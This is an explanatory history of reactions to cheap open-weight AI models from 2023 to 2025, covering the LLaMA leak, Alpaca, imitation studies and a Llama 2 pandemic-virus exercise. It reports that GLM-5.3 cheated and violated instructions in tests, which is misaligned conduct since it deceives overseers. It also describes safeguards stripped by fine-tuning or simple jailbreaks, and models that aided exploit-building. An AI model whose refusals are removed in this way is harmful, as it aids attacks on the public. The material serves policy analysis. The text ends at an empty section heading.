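# Reactions to cheap open-weight copies of frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

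## Open weights, falling costs and the two kinds of risk

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Between 2023 and 2025, developers of such models repeatedly matched, within months, abilities that had cost leading laboratories millions of dollars to create. The main episodes run from the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 to the release of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025. Researchers, funders and governments reacted to each one but disagreed about the main danger. Some mainly feared that people would use cheap, capable AI to do harm, and others that AI systems would themselves come to act against human intentions. These fears sometimes lead to different policies, and much of the argument over open models is about when the first should take priority over the second.

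### What a release gives away

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text, until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. They don't need the training data or the developer's code, and many companies that publish weights keep both private, which is why "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source".

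With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers use the model through a website or an API, an interface for other software. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, ban accounts, filter dangerous requests, fix a weakness for everybody by changing its own copy, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable, or frontier, models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights loses these options permanently. Copies sit on private machines that the developer cannot see. It can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the original download doesn't remove the copies people already have.

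One safeguard does travel with the weights, namely training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, can often undo it. Sometimes an attacker needs even less than that. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. (The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells it as a closed model, so the comparison suits their employer. AISI has no such product and met little resistance from the open models that it tested.)

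The permanence of released weights also benefits users. A hospital or company that builds on downloaded weights can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model it relies on. AISI counts this among the benefits of open release, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and a criminal can use that code to find the flaw it fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox, a web browser that some 200 million people use. The model, which criminals could also download, produced working attacks on six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 of computing each.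 A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend, so it can cause harm that nobody using the system wants. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the same GLM-5.3 cheated and violated instructions when the security company Irregular tested it. Cheating on a test does little harm, but similar behaviour could be much more serious in a far more capable system with real responsibilities. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop misaligned systems. If the systems seize power, this is usually called AI takeover.

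Open weights can make misuse more likely by spreading a capability to more people (proliferation) and leaving no one able to monitor how they use it. How much harm results depends on what those people could have done anyway. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Marginal risk later became a test in US policy.

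It is harder to say whether open weights raise or lower the risk from misalignment. If a developer discovers a dangerous tendency in its model after release, it cannot recall the model, and others may already have retrained it carelessly. But open models have mostly trailed closed ones, so if the danger comes from the most capable systems, it will probably appear first inside a closed laboratory, whatever anyone decides about open release. Some of the outside researchers who might find the problem also need weights to study.

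### Why copies get cheap

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is the standard example. It processes the words of a passage in parallel during training, while older networks processed them one at a time and left much of the hardware idle. Chips also improve, so each unit of computation costs less.

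A copier can also learn from a frontier laboratory's successful experiments without paying for the failed ones. It can read about the successes in a paper, or at least see from a rival's product that something is possible. It can also distill the rival's model, which means sending it many questions and training a weaker model to imitate its answers. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model in January 2025. It trained Alibaba's Qwen 32B on R1's outputs and published the result as part of R1's release, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Closed models can also be distilled, since customers see their answers.

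To measure how fast algorithms improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first had to build a common scale, which they describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models reach top marks on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI) within months or a few years, and two models from different periods have often taken no test in common. The team gathered 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They then gave each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

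Next they related a model's capability *C* to the computation *F* that its training consumed:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the return on extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 and the yearly rise in *b* at 0.297, so the computation needed would fall by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, each year.

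If a capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls exactly as fast as the computation needed, training it will cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three. A university department could then afford a project that once took the budget of one of the richest companies in the world.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain, though. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's models, and the families disagree:

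| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (using LLaMA 2) | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 6× (central estimate) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
| 20× (using LLaMA 3.1) | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1× a year, which means no fall in the training compute needed, to 50×. Comparing two models gives a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Qwen2-72B, which Alibaba published in June 2024, scored within a point of GPT-4 on Epoch's capability index and took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventh as many. At a sixfold reduction a year, it would have needed about a ninth as many after those fifteen months.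 The two figures are reasonably close, but they come from a single hand-picked pair.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the computation in the final training run. It would omit salaries, data and earlier experiments, whose costs don't fall sixfold a year. Other omissions raise the estimate. The calculation leaves out falling chip prices, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the data, so a developer copying a stronger model might pay less than the table suggests. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to check.

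Running a trained model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

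The target in the worked example is also fixed, whereas matching the best models available at any given time has been getting more expensive. The policy researcher Helen Toner drew this distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets in 2025.

### How far behind open models are

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023 (3.5 months in the detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied widely over that period. For a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero until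 OpenAI released o1-mini. In May 2026 Epoch AI looked at the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months.

The four-month lag depends a good deal on what "matching" means. Because capability scores are noisy, Epoch treats an open model as having caught up once the older closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

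The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. A separate comparison in 2026 used 17 benchmarks and a simpler method, which measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag was 4.3 months for any score that o1-preview set and R1 was the first open model to reach. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. On both, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since.

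The difference is most likely because makers of open models tune harder for the public tests or fail to keep the test questions out of their training data. Epoch AI suspects that its own figure is too low for much the same reason. But part of the gap on private tests may come from how the tests are run. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through third-party servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is. No choice of benchmark can correct for another bias, which is that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. Open models therefore lag further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind the ones they sell.

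For someone worried about misuse, the lag between open and closed models in a specific dangerous skill is more useful than a general average. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months, using other groups' data. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurement for hacking. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated network where a model must carry out a 32-step attack unaided, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

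AISI's estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the gap had been widening since early 2025. The two cover different skills, and AISI's newer figure is based on just two open models, so it is hard to say confidently whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

The next Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, did not settle the question. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking skill. Yet Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August, only about four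 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model may acquire a new skill well before it matches the leader's overall score, and the skill may matter more for misuse than the score.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag is less than a year in all of these estimates.

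### Release practice before 2023

AI developers had withheld weights before 2023. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and published their own version in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and offered access through an API. Openly available models of that size appeared about two years later. According to Epoch AI's records, Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, for non-commercial use only, and the BigScience collaboration published BLOOM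 in July.

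## The LLaMA leak and the $600 copy, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes. It published a paper and code, but gave the weights only to researchers whom it approved case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use, which Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Ten days later a team at Stanford University announced that it had turned the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant that seemed to rival one of OpenAI's, for less than $600.

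### Why people wanted the weights

Developers had usually tried to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, also considered the cost of running the model afterwards, which matters more once many people use it. A small model is cheaper to run, and longer training can make up for its size. Earlier research recommended training a model with 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta trained LLaMA 7B, with about 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The next size up, LLaMA 13B, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights and ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing.

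Anyone who obtains a model's weights also benefits from a design that lowers running costs. Training was still expensive. The largest version, LLaMA 65B, took about three weeks on 2,048 GPUs, and the whole project used roughly that many for five months. LLaMA 65B also fell short of OpenAI's best work. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, or 68.9% after brief fine-tuning, while an OpenAI model from 2022 scored 77.4%.

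The leaker shared the model as a torrent, a file that downloaders pass among their own computers, and posted the link on the anonymous forum 4chan. In *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge quoted the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, who had compared the leaked weights with Meta's official copy and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its way of sharing models and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". In *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Vice reported that Meta had also asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove one copy on copyright grounds.

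The leak did not surprise the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that thousands of people had access to the model and many of them probably thought it unjust for companies to hoard such models, so at least one would very likely want to leak it.

LLaMA was a base model, which the programmer Willison (2023) described as "a sentence completion engine", so people who had the weights did not yet have a chatbot. Asked how to boil an egg, a base model might continue with three more questions about eggs, because a list of questions on a web page would go on that way. Companies turn base models into assistants by training them further on examples of instructions and good answers, and collecting those examples had been slow and costly.

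### Alpaca, step by step

The Stanford team found a cheap way to get the examples, which was to have OpenAI's model write them. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, wanted a model that academics could study, since OpenAI did not let outsiders examine its own. They worked in three steps:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for an earlier project, *Self-Instruct* (2022). Of these, 25 were classification tasks, in which the model must put something into a category, and 150 were tasks of other kinds.
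2. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family that anyone could pay to use, and had it produce more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to give the same answers. This took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

The third step used 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 to train LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times as many. Stanford paid at most $4.17 per GPU-hour. At that price, training LLaMA 7B would have cost around $340,000 and LLaMA 65B about $4.3 million. The $600 therefore paid for the last and cheapest stage of a much larger investment, most of which Meta had made.

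The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The near tie surprised them, and they warned that their test was limited in scale and variety. In a sample of 179, chance could shift the result by about seven percentage points in either direction. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer does well. The team also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. Text-davinci-003 also soon stopped being a frontier model, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month.

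Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing the recipe would show people, including bad actors, how easily they could build such a model. But they argued that it might also prompt defenders to act sooner, and that it would let academics run controlled experiments. Once the recipe was out, they argued, releasing the data and code would add little further risk, because the recipe was simple enough for others to repeat. This argument about marginal risk depends on the team's first decision to publish the recipe, without which the data and code would have added more risk.

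The Stanford researchers treated the public demo, a website where anybody could talk to Alpaca, as a separate risk. They filtered harmful content with a tool from OpenAI and put a hidden statistical mark in the model's answers so that others could often recognise them. On 21 March they closed the demo, citing its cost and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The code stayed up, and by 2 April more than 2,400 people had made their own copies on GitHub, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Stanford had no control over these copies or the versions that followed. One such version, Eric Wang's Alpaca-LoRA, did the fine-tuning within hours on a single consumer graphics card.

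Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that misaligned AI could destroy humanity, wrote in a thread on 14 March that selling access to a model lets competitors copy its fine-tuning cheaply, even if they have to find their own base model (Yudkowsky, 2023). A reader asked whether this might make it uneconomical to build the largest models. Yudkowsky said that was the obvious implication, and that he would not have shared a thought about AI business that implied the opposite. For someone who fears AI takeover, cheap copying could be welcome if it made investors less willing to fund frontier models. That would only happen if the copies were good enough to take customers away, and within two months researchers were disputing whether they were.

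### The "no moat" memo

On 4 May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal document by an unnamed Google researcher. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) stressed that the document was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that protects a company from competitors. According to the researcher, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights. The researcher also argued that people would not pay for a restricted model if they could get an unrestricted one of similar quality for free.

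The researcher listed what people had done with LLaMA since the leak. By 12 March Artem Andreenko had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. On 18 March Georgi Gerganov ran it at a practical speed on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts a 7-billion-weight model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. University teams then built the chatbots Vicuna, for $300, and Koala, for $100. In the Koala team's tests, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons.

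Much of the argument rested on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model, while LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and learns a compact correction to them. A grid of weights in LLaMA 7B, for example, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to that grid as the product of two narrow grids, such as one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Such corrections are cheap to train and small enough to email, and people can add one on top of another. The Google researcher expected these improvements to accumulate until small models overtook large ones, and thought that companies that kept retraining giant models from scratch would lose such gains each time.

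On safety, the researcher concluded that Google and OpenAI kept tight control over how people used their models, but that "this control is a fiction" because anyone with forbidden purposes could use a free model instead. The memo recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models itself. In public, Google and other rivals of Meta called Meta's open approach dangerous, according to a New York Times story from the same month that the NZ Herald republished.

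### What the copies had learned

The memo's case that the gap was closing relied largely on which answers people preferred. Later in May, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether those preferences were good evidence that the gap was closing. The group had good reason to be sympathetic to imitation, since it included all seven creators of Koala.

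"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA after fine-tuning them on different amounts of ChatGPT's answers, collected from public sources. The material included about 50,000 conversations from the chat-sharing website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from online chat groups. If imitation transfers ability, more examples should bring the copy closer to ChatGPT.

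About 70 paid crowdworkers compared the answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, no matter how many examples the team added.

The clearest result came from Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with short answers. Besides the broad collection of conversations, the team tried a narrow set of 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

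| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the scores, while narrow imitation closed more than half of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues thought the drop came partly from a mismatch between chatty training examples and a test that requires short answers, so it was not purely a loss of knowledge. But a model that had absorbed ChatGPT's knowledge would have improved.

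The copies did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that copy. In one example, the copy explained a technical point in machine learning in the same format as ChatGPT, with an opening, bullet points and a summary, but got all of it wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise, or the time to look things up, tend to miss such errors. GPT-4, which the team also used as a judge, tended to miss them too, and Vicuna's makers had relied on GPT-4's ratings for their claims.

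The researchers pointed first to the amount of imitation data, which was about a thousand times smaller than the text from which a base model gets its knowledge. Fine-tuning on so little data mainly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows. It may even do harm by training the model to guess confidently when it lacks the facts. Using larger base models, by contrast, steadily improved the scores. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's creators, had suspected as much in early April, when he told The Stanford Daily that most of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model "is still a key bottleneck".

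This undermines the memo's claim that small copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT, and therefore its prediction that nobody would pay for a closed model. Much of the rest of the memo is unaffected. Gudibande and colleagues agreed that fine-tuning was cheap and easy to copy, and that a company with an equally good base model could easily reproduce a rival's behaviour. They also admitted that they had tried only simple methods on fairly small models. Later distillation, with stronger base models and better training data, achieved far more.

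The finding implies that the potential for misuse depends mostly on whoever trains and publishes the base model. A person with a few hundred dollars could make LLaMA more helpful and more obedient but could add little knowledge beyond what it had learned in Meta's training. Huang (2023) reached a similar view of the whole field that August in *Open-source Language Models*. Academics and hobbyists could only fine-tune other people's models, so open development trailed the closed companies and depended on a few well-funded companies that chose to publish their models, especially Meta. A government that wanted to limit what open models could do would therefore have needed to influence only a few companies' decisions, at least within its own country.

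The copies also produced less toxic text as they trained on more examples of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. This is a weak safeguard, since anyone making a copy can delete the refusals from the training examples.

### Who feared what

The first warnings after the leak were about crime. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." (Phishing means using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money.) CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called spam and disinformation the most practical abuses, since harder ones would take technical skill. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every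 malicious person who looked for it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about more than misuse. He wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed one was another chance for somebody to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". Clark also described a race to the bottom in which companies would go from controlling their models as tightly as possible to spreading them as widely as possible. Anthropic sells closed models, so his argument suits its commercial interests, though that does not make him wrong.

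Those who welcomed the leak mostly feared concentrated power. Di Ferrante said that open systems prevent a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few others can offer complex models. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had helped distribute the weights, looked forward to assistants that run on a person's own computer and learn from their emails. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, supported openness but said the leak would make companies less willing to trust academics with their models.

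Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the prediction of a crime wave. Slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, they wrote, and apart from one research study they knew of no documented malicious use. They did know of many people using AI to save effort or make easy money, such as students who cheated on homework. Since these cases had come to light, they reasoned, large-scale malicious use probably would have too. They argued that propagandists are not held back by the cost of writing lies, which was already very low, and that spammers' main problem is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. One of their sources on spam was a paper claiming that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose. After Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork, objected that the evidence did not support this claim, they added a correction telling readers not to rely on the paper.

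They also said what evidence would change their minds, which few others in the debate did. If reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months, people should rethink the risk, but if criminals began using open models in real attacks, that would count against open release.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, where OpenAI's Sam Altman had testified three weeks earlier and endorsed calls for a new AI regulator. They were concerned about LLaMA's potential for "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing". They also mentioned obscene material involving children, self-harm and antisemitism. The senators raised harms that people do with AI or that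 its output does to readers, but not loss of control over AI.

The senators acknowledged that open source helps science and lets a larger community find and fix weaknesses, and that putting all the expertise in a few companies could stifle competition. But they argued that "at least at this stage" a developer can update and control a centralised model more effectively when people abuse it. They asked Zuckerberg, among other things, what risk assessments Meta had made, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model is too capable to publish. The last question would matter for loss of control as well as misuse, although the senators didn't make that connection.

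Their strongest complaint was that Meta should have known the weights would spread, yet had apparently made no meaningful assessment of the consequences. Meta's paper partly supports this. Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA for toxic language, social bias and false statements, and acknowledged that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They reported no tests for fraud or malware.

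Some of the senators' other evidence was weaker. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a stranger poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA complied. But LLaMA had not been trained to refuse anything, and a scammer hardly needs AI to write such a message. They also said that deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". According to the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

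Several of the experts whom VentureBeat interviewed thought the letter misguided. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was rebuilding LLaMA's training data so that others could train similar models, had earlier helped to create a widely used spam filter. He said that spammers had much cheaper ways of producing messages. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because it was less capable than the largest closed models. He preferred to regulate uses of AI and not its availability. He and William Falcon, a software executive, also pointed out that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released a better open model, which Congress could do nothing about. (Prakash and Falcon both ran businesses that benefited from open models.)

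### Which harms appeared

By the time of the senators' letter, three months after the leak, there was some evidence for the test that Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed. The senators had strong reason to name the worst uses of LLaMA, but the only use by members of the public that they named was on Tinder, where people had generated dating profiles and automated their conversations. They also said that Alpaca's demo had closed because it gave false and troubling answers.

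The more serious cases in the letter involved systems other than LLaMA. People had made pornographic deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, so the harassment the senators feared had already happened with an open model, though not a language model. For malware, phishing and fraud, the senators cited a Europol report about ChatGPT, a closed model, and OpenAI's control over it had not prevented those abuses.

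Misuse on private machines is unusually hard to find, and a letter to a chief executive is not a systematic search for it. The victim of a phishing email cannot tell which model wrote it, if any did. In March, The Decoder had asked in *Meta's LLaMA leak* whether anyone would be able to detect the misuse or would simply suffer the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to a similar question that software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in large quantities. That might reveal large amounts of AI spam, but it would not show whether the spam came from a leaked model or a paid service. The lack of known cases by June is therefore evidence against an immediate, obvious crime wave of the sort Ladish predicted, but much weaker evidence against smaller or more careful abuse.

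The 2023 prediction that open models would help attackers create malware looks more accurate now than it did then, though not because of LLaMA. The open-weight model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks in 2026 was far more capable than any model in the 2023 leak. The prediction was early, and the harm it described required much better base models.

Meta became more open. In the week of the leak it said it would keep sharing its research, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. On 18 July, six weeks after the senators wrote, it released Llama 2, this time with a licence that allowed commercial use. The main exception was aimed at competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, Fortune (2023) reported. In November Meta said that sharing its AI had so far had no downside, according to Bloomberg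 (2023). By then a group of researchers had tested whether Llama 2 could help someone obtain a pandemic virus.

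## The pandemic-virus exercise with Llama 2, its funders and its critics

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues described an exercise in which 17 people sought the model's help in obtaining a pandemic virus (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). Most of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics. None of the 17 obtained a complete plan. The researchers still concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the means of mass killing, and critics replied that the exercise could not have shown this.

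### Two versions of one model

Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about future models. They wanted to know what would happen if a developer built a much better model, trained it to refuse every dangerous request and then published the weights. To imitate that situation, they told participants to play a bioterrorist who never hides his intentions. Even a model with imperfect safeguards usually refuses such a person, so the standard version of Llama 2, which they called "Base", could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Outside developers had already retrained the other version, called "Spicy", to answer anything, and it stood in for the same future model with its safeguards removed.

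The participants ranged from people with no background in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology. They spent one to three hours putting their requests to both versions, using either answer to frame the next question, and could search the web for papers the models suggested. The researchers chose the 1918 pandemic influenza virus as the target because people today have enough immunity to related viruses that it would probably fail to spread.

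Eleven of the 17 participants kept closely to the instruction to be openly malicious. Base nearly always refused them, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found Spicy much more useful than Base. The researchers then compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information needed to obtain the virus. No participant had gathered enough to obtain it by any route, though one came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for somebody with suitable laboratory skills.

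The participants' preference for Spicy is hard to interpret. Nearly all the knowledge in both versions came from Meta's training, and they differed mainly in whether they refused to answer. Someone who got answers from Spicy and refusals from the other version would find Spicy more useful, even if a search engine would have been better than both.

Gopal and colleagues also tested Spicy themselves. For each checklist item that a participant had missed, they asked Spicy a suitable question, and it could supply the answer every time. They reported that it could lead someone along the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". The researchers could meet this demanding condition because they already knew the answers, but participants lost a lot of time to facts and references that the models had made up, and people who can reliably spot such errors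 need the least help.

The researchers had firmer evidence about cost. Meta had used 1,720,320 GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 2. At $15 to $25 an hour for a rented server with eight GPUs, repeating that training would have cost an outsider between $3.2 million and $5.4 million. The researchers used a figure of about $5 million. Spicy's makers had spent about $200. As with Alpaca, the small sum paid only for a final stage of training, but that stage was enough to remove the safeguards. Later tests of open models, including the attacks on GLM-5.3 in 2026, have supported the researchers' argument that safeguards can be removed cheaply.

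### The proposal for liability and insurance

Gopal and colleagues wrote that, as makers of open-source software, they "profoundly regret these findings". They accepted that existing models had arguably not reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, but said that future models would.

The paper proposed making developers liable rather than imposing a ban. It noted that under the European Union's draft AI Act, a model's developer would probably not be liable if a terrorist used an altered copy to start a pandemic. Liability would fall on whoever had altered and published the copy, who might be impossible to identify. The paper recommended that lawmakers treat developers more like the owners of nuclear power plants, who must pay for the damage their plants cause even if they are not at fault. A developer that published a model's weights, or failed to protect them from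 theft, would be liable for damage above a very high threshold, whoever caused it. The law could set the threshold as a fraction of the deaths or economic losses from Covid-19, and could also cap a developer's total payment.

Developers would have to carry insurance, and those without it would face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would want to know what a model could do before they set a price, so developers would have a reason to hire good independent testers, and the government would not need to choose the tests. A model that could not contribute to a catastrophe would cost little or nothing to insure.

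1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who opposed restrictions on open models, thought the proposed insurance requirement would amount to a ban. If the government had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, 1a3orn wrote, developers would never have released 99.9% of it. Another critic asked why the law should hold an AI company liable and not Google, which also helps people find dangerous information. One of the paper's authors answered that insurance would be far cheaper if good tests showed a model to be safe.

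That answer depends on insurers being able to price the risk. They usually work from past claims, and there have been none for an AI-assisted pandemic. Even ordinary biological attacks are rare. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, later counted 36 among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. With so little data, an insurer might charge a very high premium or refuse cover, which could make a harmless model as hard to release as a dangerous one. The proposal needed good tests of how much models add to the risk, and in 2023 there were hardly any.

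### The missing control group

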